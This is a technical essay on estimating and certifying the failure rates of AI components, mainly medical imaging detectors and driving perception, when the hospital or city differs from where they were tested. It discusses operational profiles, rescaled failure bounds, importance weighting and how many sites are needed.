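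A few researchers estimate the variation between sites separately from sampling error. Van Calster and colleagues report on a formula for predicting hospital deaths from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, there were 0.65 times as many deaths as predicted, and the 95% prediction interval for a new site ran from 0.23 to 1.89. At a new site, the formula could therefore predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

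Labels are a harder problem, because a difference in labelling looks the same as a difference in failures. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, seven expert radiologists judged the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on only 52. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of X-rays at each of two hospitals, and the reference labels are wrong on 2% at one and 10% at the other, independently of the model's errors. The measured error rates will be 6.8% and 14%, and the difference comes entirely from the labels. But if the hospitals label differently because they want the model to flag different things, the difference in failures is real.

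Selective publication probably makes sites look more alike than they are. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected AUCs from the abstracts of medical papers and found suspiciously many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the thresholds researchers use to call a model good or excellent. Van Calster and colleagues worry that journals encourage teams to report one favourable site by demanding an external validation. Spectacular failures can be published too, so selection may sometimes exaggerate the differences between sites.

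The objection that sensors change along with the place is stronger for driving than for medicine. A model bought for a hospital has to work with that hospital's scanner, but a car takes its sensors with it. Wang and colleagues' results came from different lidars, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if one fleet moved. The Singapore-to-Boston comparison avoids this problem, but its results were reported as AP for detection.

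The mammography results hold up against these objections. Mia's false-alarm rates in Grampian and at the other UK sites are error rates measured at a fixed threshold, the samples were far too large for chance to explain the gap, and no plausible disagreement over who had cancer could produce it. But the fracture detector tested in three European hospitals and Waymo's taxis in five American cities showed no clear overall difference between sites. The evidence therefore shows that the pfd can differ greatly between sites, but not that it always does. This is nearly enough for the argument against a single number, because reviewers have found no published facts that predict which sites will do worse, so a certifier has to allow for worse performance at any of them.

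### Certificates do not have to state one number for one profile

The premise about certificates describes a common form of claim, such as the one behind the matching condition in IEC 61508, but assessors can also write other kinds.

A conditional claim names the population and conditions it covers. Strigini and Littlewood's manual already allowed a customer to specify a separate profile and reliability requirement for each situation in which the software would run. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine crash reports and records of human takeovers in automated cars and conclude that the domain of use is "part of the claim itself". In an invented example from Zhao, the operator of a customer-support chatbot accepts a particular version for billing disputes, with a stated population of customers, only if the 95% upper confidence bound on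 the chance of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. If tests gave an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, the operator would have to reject the claim for those customers, and any other population would need its own test.

A worst-case claim gives the highest pfd that any profile in a set produces, so it holds for all of them. Zhao cites a result from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Its inferred reliability changed substantially with the assumed mix of the two. If each set is representative of its kind of question, the error rate is between 9.1% and 44.8% for any mix, so a claim of "at most 44.8%" is true even when the mix is unknown.

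Both kinds of claim have drawbacks. If the set of profiles is wide enough to include every conceivable hospital, the worst case may be close to 100%, and the certificate is true but useless. If the set is narrow, a new hospital may fall outside it. A conditional claim requires somebody at each site to check the conditions, including ones that look irrelevant, like the software version of a mammography machine. Still, these forms of claim weaken the conclusion. No single figure can be exactly right at sites whose pfds differ, but an upper bound can hold at all of them, and it is useful if it is low enough.

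### When a pooled profile is well defined

A pooled profile is a weighted average of the profiles of the sites:

P_pool(x) = Σ w_i × P_i(x), where the weights w_i add up to 1

For a manufacturer who sells to any hospital, nothing determines how to weight the hospitals. Equal weights give a small clinic as much influence as a large hospital, while weights based on patient numbers give large hospitals most of the influence. The weights also change with deployment. Phoenix accounted for 56% of the driverless miles in the insurers' study of Waymo, which ended in 2024, but only 34% of the miles in the company's own figures to June 2026. If a fracture detector spread from hospitals like the invented A, with a pfd of 1.9%, to hospitals like B, with 5.5%, its pooled pfd would rise each year even if neither the software nor any hospital changed.

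A closed network such as a national screening programme, however, can calculate the weights, because it knows how many women each centre screens. If one centre reads 60,000 mammograms a year and two others read 20,000 each, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying the pooled pfd by the yearly total of 100,000 mammograms gives the expected number of errors per year. Strigini and Littlewood accept an average profile for predicting the total loss over all installations when each failure causes a known loss. They add that owners often also want to know that no environment is so much worse than the average that the system is unsuitable there.

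The objection to pooling therefore applies to anyone responsible for a single centre, but not to someone responsible for the whole network. Even in a closed network, the pooled profile is definite only while the machines and patient numbers stay as they were when they were counted.

### Four meanings of "no single profile"

The formula above produces a common profile for any group of sites and any choice of weights. The claim that no single profile exists must therefore mean something other than that none can be written down, and it has at least four possible interpretations.

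The claim that no single operational profile exists may mean that no profile is true of every site. The evidence for this is overwhelming, and includes the network that could recognise hospitals. Differences between sites' profiles matter for certification only to the extent that failure rates differ too.

The claim that no single operational profile exists may also mean that no profile is stable. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations performed in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. Predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors, and deaths fell because the same risk factors had become less dangerous. The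 AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so checking the AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. If a profile is unstable, it is still possible to make a claim about the present, but the claim needs an expiry date and monitoring.

The findings could also be read as showing that a profile exists but is unknown. A hospital still has a definite profile in any given month, and testers can sample it from the archive without describing it. Not knowing the profile is most serious for new products, which have no archive. Strigini and Littlewood warn that forecasts of how people will use a new system are often inaccurate, since users find unforeseen uses for it.

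Finally, the claim may mean that no profile is the relevant one for a particular patient or city. More data alone cannot settle this, because the difficulty lies in the concept of probability.

### One event, many reference classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class is used. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell the case of Alfred, who is among 1,000 people at a rodeo. Only 10 of them paid to get in, so the probability that Alfred did not pay is 99%. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten Scouts at the rodeo paid, which makes the probability 10%. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians paid, which makes the probability 33%. Nobody else there is both a Scout and a Canadian, so there are no data for the class that fits him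 best.

A woman who attended screening in Grampian during the software upgrades likewise belonged to several groups, including the women screened by the service, those screened on an upgraded machine, and those of her own age. Mia could have had a different false-alarm rate in each. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures whose AUC depended on which patients were compared. On the whole test set, the AUC was 0.78. It fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex and similar facts. When they also matched on facts about the hospital's process, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it was 0.52, which is close to guessing. The model and the source of the images were the same each time.

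Choosing the narrowest class does not solve the problem. That class contains a single image, on which a frozen component either fails or does not, so the probability is 0 or 1. Any pfd between 0 and 1 therefore comes from grouping an image with others, and the assessor picks the group. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, illustrate the general point with a die, whose roll is random to someone who only watches it but predictable to someone who could measure its starting position and every rotation. Narrower groups also contain less data. Roth and Tolbert point out that if an insurer considers only people identical to the customer in every way, the class is empty.

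The reference class problem is often seen as a weakness of the theory that defines probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that informative versions of the other main theories, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, also have it. Hájek divides the problem into two questions. The first is what an event's true probability is, apart from any class. Hájek answers that no such probability exists, because probability is fundamentally conditional and always has the form "the probability of A given B". The second is which of the many conditional probabilities a person should act on, and Hájek concedes that this remains open.

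The operational profile fits the first answer well, since it is the B in the probability of A given B, where A is failure and B is a certain pattern of use. We still have to choose which profile to act on, but the choice is less arbitrary than in Alfred's case because it depends on the decision. A national programme forecasting its errors needs the pooled profile, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the detector needs its own. A doctor with one patient wants the narrowest class that still has enough data, and two careful assessors may disagree about which class that is.

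Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. If two models fit all the available data equally well but often disagree, the outcomes for the people on whom they disagree will show that at least one model is wrong and how to correct it. Two well-tested models therefore cannot keep disagreeing about a large part of the population. This result is helpful within one hospital, but its definitions assume a single fixed distribution. Two models could agree on nearly every patient at one hospital and disagree widely at another whose images look different.

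### What learned image components add to an old point

Software reliability engineers reached most of this conclusion long ago. Strigini and Littlewood wrote in 1997 that for many applications, such as word processors and spreadsheets, it makes no sense to talk of "the" operational profile. They noted that a tester can construct an average user, but perhaps no actual user has that profile. Even a car has a different failure probability with each driver, because drivers accelerate and change gear differently. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) add in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that for digital systems, unlike mechanical and electrical equipment, failure-free operation in one context usually gives no grounds for expecting acceptable performance in a similar one.

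Zhao applies the same principle to large language models and argues that reliability is specific to users. On this view, an assessor should ask how often a specified population will encounter a specified failure with a frozen version of the service, rather than how good the model is in general. Zhao's paper is a research agenda, and nobody has validated the framework as a whole. Zhao also accepts that the data for a small group of users may be too thin for an estimate, in which case the assessor should report a conservative bound or state that the evidence does not support the claim.

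Learned image components make the old principle harder to apply. Engineers can list how two plants with the same control system differ, for example in the age of their equipment or the products they make, but staff in X-ray departments may be unable to see how their departments differ. A learned component may also rely on a shortcut, whereas conventional control software is less likely to contain an unintended rule.

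Images also vary within what a person would call one demand. Zhao's comparison is with a calculator that ignores spaces, so that "17+25" gives the same answer however the user types it. An image classifier may give different answers for two pictures that a person cannot tell apart. Zhao therefore factors the profile much as Strigini and Littlewood do with modes, but here the parts are a demand *d* and its concrete versions *x*:

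P(x) = P(d) × K(x | d)

Local probabilistic robustness is Zhao's term for the chance that the component works correctly across the versions of one demand. The Grampian upgrade changed K but left P(d) much the same.

K is difficult to estimate. Two images with similar pixel values may not represent the same demand, and generating artificial variations does not show how often they occur in practice. A representative sample of a hospital's own images already contains the variation in its natural proportions, and Zhao warns against counting it again as a separate risk.

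## How far does a failure bound move when the site differs from the test profile?

A manufacturer with good test results from one hospital would like to use them at the next without repeating the whole test. If it knows how common each demand class is at both sites, it can calculate the failure bound that the old results support at the new one, starting from the standard bound for a test without failures.

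### The bound from a failure-free test

The Sizewell B calculation works for any number of tests and any level of confidence. A component with pfd q has a chance of (1 − q)^N of getting through N independent demands without a failure. For confidence 1 − α, the bound is the q at which this chance equals α, namely q = 1 − α^(1/N). For large N this is almost exactly

bound = ln(1/α) / N

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 3.0, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 1,000. At 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is 4.6, which gives the roughly 4,600 tests for a reactor protection system.

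The bound depends on the strength of the test evidence, and the true pfd may be far lower. If the bound rises when the component moves to another hospital, the component does not necessarily fail more often there, because the rise comes from the old tests covering that hospital less well.

### Why the worst case falls on one class

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what remains of the bound when the shares of the demand classes change. They describe the test by n_i, the number of clean tests in each class i, and the new site by p_i, the probability that a demand there belongs to class i. Nobody knows the component's failure rate q_i in each class. The pfd at the new site is

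pfd = Σ p_i × q_i

The clean test limits these failure rates jointly. The chance of seeing no failure is the product of (1 − q_i)^n_i over all classes, and the assessor considers only combinations of failure rates for which this product is at least α. Since (1 − q)^n is never larger than e^(−qn), every such combination also satisfies a simpler condition:

Σ n_i × q_i ≤ ln(1/α)

Bishop and Povyakalo use the simpler condition. It admits some extra combinations, so it can make the bound too high but never too low.

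The product n_i × q_i is the number of failures to expect in the tests of class i. At 95% confidence, the condition therefore allows about three expected failures over the whole test. The worst case distributes these three among the classes so that the pfd at the new site is as high as possible. One expected failure in class i corresponds to a failure rate of 1/n_i there and adds p_i/n_i to the pfd. All three therefore go to the class with the largest p_i/n_i, which is the class with the fewest tests relative to its use:

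bound = max(p_i / n_i) × ln(1/α)

The bound for a site is the standard bound multiplied by S, the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share of the tests. If the test shares match the site, p_i/n_i equals 1/N in every class, so S is 1 and the formula reduces to the standard bound.

Suppose an improved fracture detector passes 3,000 tests without a failure at hospital A from the opening example, where 10% of cases are hard. At hospital B half of the cases are hard, so S is 5 and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.005. If the tests had taken place at B, the share of easy cases would rise from 50% to 90% on moving to A, so S would be 1.8 and the bound 0.0018. The bound loosens in both directions, although A has the easier cases, because a test without failures gives no information about which classes are easy. It always loosens when the shares differ, because they add up to 1 at both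 sites, so at least one class must be more common at the new site.

A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so no class can add more than its own share p_i to the pfd. The formula stays within this limit if the worst class has at least three tests (five at 99% confidence). With fewer tests, the component in the worst case always fails on that class, and the remaining expected failures fall on the next-worst one.

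### Five types of X-ray

Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example has 3,000 tests in five unnamed classes. In the table, these classes are types of X-ray for a fracture detector. Four are X-rays of different body regions taken in the radiology department, and the fifth is any X-ray taken at the bedside with a portable machine. At the new hospital, the share of bedside X-rays is 0.1 higher than in the test profile, and the share of wrist and hand X-rays is 0.1 lower.

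| Type of X-ray | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share at new hospital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip and pelvis | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| Knee and lower leg | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1 |
| Bedside, any region | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| Ankle and foot | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1 |
| Wrist and hand | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 |

The largest ratio is 51, so the formula raises the bound from 0.001 to 0.051. An exact calculation, without the simplified condition, gives 0.040. A detector that failed on 39% of bedside X-rays would handle six in a row without failing about 5% of the time. Bedside X-rays make up 10.2% of the site's X-rays, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. The bound grew forty-fold, although the case mix changed for a tenth of the X-rays, because only six tests cover that tenth.

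Bishop and Povyakalo also express the loss as a number of tests. Dividing the 3,000 tests by 51 leaves 59 "relevant" tests that match the new hospital's mix of X-rays, made up of all six bedside X-rays and about 53 of the others. The remaining tests add nothing to the bound. About 75 failure-free tests on X-rays drawn at random from the new hospital's archive would also support a bound of 0.040.

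The bound uses the largest ratio because a real detector's failures could all be in one class. An older formula by Ehrenberger instead averages the ratios, weighting each class by its share at the new site, which spreads the possible failures over all the classes. In this example the average is 6, which gives a bound of 0.006. (Bishop and Povyakalo give 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).) Both figures are well below the true 0.040.

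### Extra tests in rare classes

Testers can protect the bound in advance by testing rare classes more often than their expected share requires. If a class gets N × Δ extra tests, its share can grow by Δ without changing the bound. For bedside X-rays and a Δ of 0.1, that means 300 extra tests. The detector then has 306 clean bedside tests, and the bound at the new hospital is 0.102 × 3.0 / 306, which is 0.001 again.

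If hips and pelvises grew instead, from 7.8% to 17.8% of cases, the bound would grow about 2.3-fold, which is now the most it can grow when any single class gains 10 percentage points. Adding 10% more tests has cut that worst case from 40-fold to 2.3-fold. With 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, or 50% more in total, the bound stays at 0.001 as long as no class gains more than 10 percentage points.

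Protecting the bound takes less extra testing for reactors. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 50 very rare classes of incident and require at least five tests for each. This adds at most 250 tests to about 4,600, and covers a rise in any of these classes to about 0.1% of demands. That is a wide margin for an incident with an estimated probability of one in a million. Without the extra tests, even a small error in that estimate could raise the bound a hundredfold.

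Hospitals differ by much more. If Indiana's outpatients in the pneumonia study had no bedside X-rays, the failure bound at Mount Sinai would stay above 50% however many tests the model passed in Indiana without a failure. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were taken at the bedside, and with no tests of that type, the bound must include all of them as possible failures.

An assessor who knows almost nothing about the new site can set a maximum share of demands for each class and test the class in proportion to that maximum. To support a pfd of 0.001 at 95% confidence when no class exceeds half of all demands, the detector needs 1,500 clean tests in each class, or 7,500 for five classes. With no maximum, it needs 3,000 in each, or 15,000 in total, and the bound is then a worst-case claim that holds for every possible case mix. The total is proportional to the number of classes, so 100 classes with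 no maximum would take 300,000 tests.

### Rescaling by code execution rates

An earlier paper, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002), describes a profile by how often each segment of the program runs. Its bound applies to a program whose developers correct faults as they appear. After T tests, any one fault has a chance of at most 1/(eT) of causing a failure on the next test, where e is about 2.718, because testers will probably have found a large fault by then and a small one rarely causes a failure.

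Bishop then assumes that each fault lies in a single segment and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. If the new profile runs a segment twice as often, the bound for a fault there doubles. The scale factor for the whole program is the average of the segments' scale factors, weighted by segment length in lines of code.

One test of the theory used a reactor trip program with 12 known faults. If testers drew input values mostly from the middle of their range and users supplied mostly extreme values, the failure bound was predicted to rise by a factor of 346. With test values spread evenly, the predicted factor was 1.2. For the profile changes that Bishop plotted, the failure rates calculated from the known faults stayed within the rescaled bounds. The practical advice is again to add tests where there are few, in this case for rarely executed code.

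This approach does not suit a neural network, because nearly all of the network's code runs on every input. A typical image classifier performs the same multiplications and additions for every X-ray, and only the numbers differ. The execution rates are the same at every hospital, so the scale factor is 1 whatever changes. It would have been 1 for the Grampian upgrade that roughly tripled Mia's recall rate. In a network, the values reaching a segment normally change while its execution rate does not, and Bishop concedes that such cases leave the proportionality assumption open to challenge.

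Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that measures of a neural network's internal structure do not prove that the network works for its intended use. Testers sometimes use one such measure, a count of the artificial neurons that respond strongly to an image, and this count varies between images.

### Do the assumptions hold for images?

Bishop and Povyakalo's method lets the class shares change but assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same. The Grampian upgrade violated this assumption. If the classes are women with cancer and women without, S is close to 1 and the bound hardly moves. Making the new software version its own class does not help at first, because that class has no tests on the day of the upgrade. Once every machine has the new version, the untested class makes up all demands and the bound is 100%.

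*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares 15 networks that sort white blood cells into the same five types on images from different sources. Both accuracy and the reliability of the networks' confidence scores fell on the new images. A network's accuracy on familiar images did not predict how well it would cope with new ones. The sources used different scanners, but other differences between them may also have contributed.

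The method also needs a list of classes. In a mailing-list post in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, Bishop (2017) says that an input profile can be defined in "certain highly constrained situations", such as nuclear protection. Wiesbrock tries to build a list of classes for a camera system that detects obstacles in front of automated trains. The list describes track, signals, weather and other objects, and how they depend on each other, which rules out combinations such as skiers in hot, dry regions. Testers can then sort existing test images into these classes and weight the results by how often they expect each class to occur in use.

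Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. The rescaling needs that uniformity, but Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could divide the classes this way systematically with realistic resources. Finer classes also leave fewer tests in each.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how quickly the numbers shrink. They sorted the results of an object detector on a large American driving dataset by weather and time of day. Overall, it found 16,101 of 24,650 pedestrians, or 65%. The results for some of the situations were:

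| Situation | Pedestrians | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

There was only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. If 5% of pedestrians in another city appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, the ratio for that class would be 56, but at the rates in the table the share of pedestrians found would fall only from 65% to 63%. However, the 22 cases in that class are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 8% to 45%. That range assumes the cases are independent, which they may not be, because pedestrians in the same picture share the same fog.

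Sorting errors also affect the estimates. Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into other classes, as a faulty weather label would. The estimate for snowy nights changed only moderately because that class had plenty of data, but even a few misplaced results visibly raised the estimate for fog. If 1% of the clear-day pedestrians, about 42 people, were wrongly labelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the share of pedestrians detected in that class would appear to be about 50% instead of 23%.

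The bound assumes a test without failures, and none of the medical tools or driving detectors in the earlier sections would get through 3,000 demands without one. Bishop's post gives a version that allows for failures, in which the pfd in operation is at most S times the pfd under test. This limit is useful only when the pfd or the shift is small. With a pfd of 2% and an S of 51, it is above 100%. For components that fail this often, an assessor does better to estimate each class's failure rate separately and weight the results, as Wiesbrock and Herd and colleagues do.

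### Weighting single images instead of classes

Recent methods replace the list of classes with a weight for each test image, equal to the image's probability at the new site divided by its probability in the test data. This is called importance weighting, and the weight is the ratio p_i/p̂_i for a class containing one image. The weighted share of failures in the old test then estimates the pfd at the new site.

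Much of this work concerns conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of possible answers, such as a range of tumour volumes. Labelled images are used to work out how wide the set must be to contain the true answer at least, for example, 95% of the time. If a set that misses the true answer counts as a failure, the rate of such misses is a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Weighting the labelled images adjusts the guarantee to a new hospital.

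Since nobody knows the probability of an image, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) falls back on known proportions of cats and dogs for its experiments. *COMPASS* (2025), a method for medical image segmentation, which means outlining structures in scans, instead trains a second classifier to tell the test images from those of the new site. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) does this for three-dimensional scans, using the network's internal features in place of the pixels. The weight of a test image is

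w = (number of test images / number of new images) × c / (1 − c)

where c is the probability that the classifier gives to the image being from the new site. If there are equally many of both and c is 0.8, the image counts four times. The new images need no labels, which makes the method attractive to a hospital. The guarantee in *COMPASS*, however, holds exactly only for the true weights, and with estimated weights it is as good as the estimate.

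Hospitals may be too different for these weights to work. If the new site is Mount Sinai, a classifier as good as Zech and colleagues' hospital-recognising network would give almost every NIH image a c near zero, and so a weight near zero. The estimate would then depend on the few images that the classifier got wrong. The two distributions barely overlap, and weighting cannot make up for the lack of test images like those at the new site.

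Weighting by simpler features instead of whole images restores the overlap, but failure rates can then vary again. A frozen component's failure rate for a given image stays the same almost automatically, whereas two images with the same features can get the same weight although the component handles them differently. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) calculates its weights from recorded attributes alone. Such weights can correct for a different mix of those attributes, but not for a scanner change that the attributes do not record.

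Even for whole images, both sites have to use the same labelling rules. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) points out that chest X-ray datasets from different hospital systems also differ in their labelling. Mount Sinai, for example, counted pneumonia more liberally. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that needs no labels from the new site, but its users must make sure that labelling has not changed. MOVAL estimates performance from the model's own confidence scores, adjusted for each class on labelled data, and was stable in most of 6,572 test scenarios. However, confidence scores became less reliable on new images in the blood-cell study, and MOVAL gives an estimate without an upper bound.

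### What very large weights do

A small difference between two profiles can produce very large weights. Wang and Goel (2026) construct a case in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* where a small share of the new demands falls in a region that the test data hardly cover. If 1% of the new images belong to a type that made up one in a million test images, each test image of that type gets a weight of about 10,000, and a single one can determine the result.

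Wang and Goel cap the weights and then require a slightly stricter guarantee to make up for the share of use that the cap leaves out. In this example the cap leaves out almost the full 1%, much as an untested class adds its whole share to Bishop and Povyakalo's bound. They tried the method on wildlife camera photographs, and it gave more stable results than ordinary weighting. The method assumes that the true weights at least approximately follow a formula from a family chosen in advance.

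An older method, in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021), randomly discards tests so that the rest look like a sample from the new site, then calculates an exact bound from them. On average it keeps 1 test in b, where b is an upper limit on the weights. With b = 51, as in the X-ray example, it would keep about 59 of the 3,000 tests, the same number that Bishop and Povyakalo call relevant.

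Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the largest weight can overstate the effect of a shift. In one example a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the data and 1% of use, so its weight is about 21. For a target failure rate of at most 5%, the shift has about the same effect as having 5 times less data, not 21 times less, because the effect depends on the average weight over the 5% of use with the highest weights, and the subgroup is only a fifth of that. For a target of 0.1%, the 0.1% of use with the highest weights would lie entirely within the subgroup, so the factor would be 21 again. Safety claims usually have targets this low, so the largest weight remains the right measure for them. Pournaderi also assumes the largest possible weight is known, and warns that the largest weight observed in a sample is not a certified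 maximum.

Unknown weights can make certification impossible unless they have some structure. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a system that may decline to answer. Its operator wants to guarantee that at most a certain share of its answers are wrong and that it answers at least a certain share of demands. They prove that if the assessor knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can certify both guarantees for every shift within that limit, however much data it has.

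Certification becomes possible again if the assessor divides the demands in advance into groups within which the weight is constant, in effect a list of demand classes. In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' procedure issued a certificate in 583 when it was given the exact weights and in 8 when it estimated them from such groups. None of these certificates was false. On real data, which were questions about texts and not images, it issued no certificate.

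## What does an average over many sites say about one site, or about the next one?

Rescaling a bound requires a good description of the new hospital. A manufacturer that has tested its component at many hospitals can instead treat those hospitals as a sample. The spread of the component's failure rates across them gives some information about untested hospitals.

### Three claims from one set of results

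Statisticians describe this with a two-level model. At the upper level, each site has its own pfd, written q, and the values of q follow some distribution over all the sites where the component might be used. At the lower level, the component fails on each demand at a site with probability q. The result of a test at one hospital depends on which X-rays arrived there, and the result of a test at 20 hospitals also depends on which 20 took part.

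Suppose researchers test a fracture detector on 500 fractures at each of 20 hospitals and it misses 10% of them overall. They might want to make any of three claims:

- An average claim: over all hospitals, the mean miss rate is about 10%.
- A named-site claim: at one particular hospital, the miss rate is at most some figure.
- A next-site claim: a hospital outside the study will probably have a miss rate below some figure.

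A claim about the average over sites suits a national programme that wants to forecast its errors, and so does a pooled profile. A hospital in the study can use its own 500 cases to support a claim about itself. Most buyers need a claim about the next site, because most hospitals took no part in the study.

### Surviving a run of demands

For a component that must never fail dangerously, the important figure is the chance of getting through t demands without a failure, which is (1 − q)^t if q is the probability of failure per demand (pfd). Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, consider an assessor who knows the mean pfd but not how the pfd varies. One of their cases is a system installed at several sites, where records give an average pfd but suggest that the true pfd differs between sites for unknown reasons. They prove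 that treating the mean as the true pfd never overstates the chance that a randomly chosen copy survives the t demands.

For a given mean pfd, variation between sites raises the average chance of survival because (1 − q)^t is a convex function of q. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If two sites start with the same pfd, and one gets better by the same amount as the other gets worse, the better site's chance of survival rises by more than the other's falls.

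In the following example, half of the sites have a pfd of 0.0001 and half have a pfd of 0.001.

| | pfd | Chance of surviving 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Good site | 0.0001 | 90% |
| Bad site | 0.001 | 37% |
| Randomly chosen site | 0.0001 or 0.001 | 64% |
| Calculated from the mean pfd | 0.00055 | 58% |

The figure of 58% is pessimistic for a randomly chosen site but far too optimistic for a bad one.

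A site has 0.55 failures in 1,000 demands on average, whether or not sites differ. If they do differ, more of the failures happen at the bad sites. Some of these fail two or three times, but only the first failure counts against survival, so more sites survive. In the most extreme case, a few sites fail on every demand and the rest never fail. Strigini and Wright compare a system with a mean pfd of 1 in 10,000 and hardly any spread to one that is close to this extreme and has a mean of 1 in 100. The first survives 1,000 demands with a probability of 0.905 and the second, despite its higher mean pfd, with a probability of nearly 0.99.

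This advantage leaves people at the bad sites worse off. Strigini and Wright acknowledge that customers might find it "morally repugnant" to receive a dangerous item "by lottery". They also expect regulators to prefer a system with less spread, even if accidents are then more likely, because the public would blame the regulators if an accident exposed a system that had been very dangerous from the start. Between hospitals, the lottery would also be unfair, because a hospital's pfd depends on its machines and patients, so the same hospitals would lose every time.

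A manufacturer does not gain from the spread either if one dangerous failure at any site forces it to change the software at all of them. With five good and five bad sites, the chance that all ten handle 1,000 demands each without a dangerous failure is 0.4%, the same as for ten sites that all have the mean pfd.

Testing at a site can avoid some of the harm, because it helps to show whether the site is a good one. If a site in the example has no failures in 1,000 test demands, the chance that it is a good one rises from 50% to 71%.

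The theorem has two limits for medical imaging. First, it concerns only the first failure, and a tool that misses several percent of fractures will fail within 1,000 demands at any hospital. For such a tool the number of failures matters, and the mean pfd predicts the average number across sites but not the number at a given site. Second, the theorem covers only a single uncertain pfd, and it may not hold for two components that back each other up. Suppose that a detector and a human reader each miss 1% of fractures at half of the hospitals and 10% at the other half, where the images are poor, and that their misses are otherwise independent. Multiplying their average miss rates (5.5% each) gives 0.3% of fractures missed by both. The true average is 0.5%, because both do badly at the same hospitals.

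### Why 10,000 X-rays can be worth 910

X-rays from one hospital share machines, staff and a local population, so they resemble each other more than X-rays from different hospitals do. Another case from the same hospital therefore adds less information about the average than a case from a new hospital. Statisticians measure the effect by the intra-site correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between sites. If N cases come in groups of m per site, they are worth only

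N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. With a ρ of 0.02, the 10,000 fractures in the 20-hospital study are worth 10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.02), or about 910.

At a mean miss rate of 10%, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the hospitals' miss rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. Treating the 10,000 cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.4% to 10.6% for the mean, but the correct interval is about 8% to 12%.

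Collecting more cases at the same hospitals hardly helps. If the correlation between cases from the same hospital is 0.02, even unlimited X-rays from each of 20 hospitals provide no more information than 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 independent cases. One of the methods that Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) propose in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* draws one observation at random from each group and ignores the rest. The resulting sample is independent, but 20 hospitals would provide only 20 cases.

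### How many sites are enough?

The simplest way to support a claim about the next site is to count sites. The assessor first decides what makes a site acceptable, for example a miss rate below 15%. If a share γ of all sites is acceptable, the chance that n randomly chosen sites are all acceptable is γ^n. This is the same calculation as for a test without failures, with sites in place of demands.

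Nuclear engineers call this result Wilks' formula. The German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to their field in the early 1990s, according to Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*. The formula requires n to be large enough that 1 − γ^n reaches the desired confidence. The table applies it to sites.

| Sites tested, all acceptable | Share of all sites that is acceptable, with 95% confidence | Confidence that at least 95% of sites are acceptable |
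|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% or more | 14% |
| 5 | 55% or more | 23% |
| 10 | 74% or more | 40% |
| 20 | 86% or more | 64% |
| 59 | 95% or more | 95% |

Even if the three hospitals that tested RBfracture had been chosen at random and all judged acceptable, they would thus support only the claim that at least 37% of hospitals are acceptable. On the same assumptions, Mia's seven sites in the UK and Hungary would support a claim of at least 65%. That leaves room for about a third of sites to be unacceptable, so Mia's very high false-alarm rate in Grampian does not contradict the earlier result.

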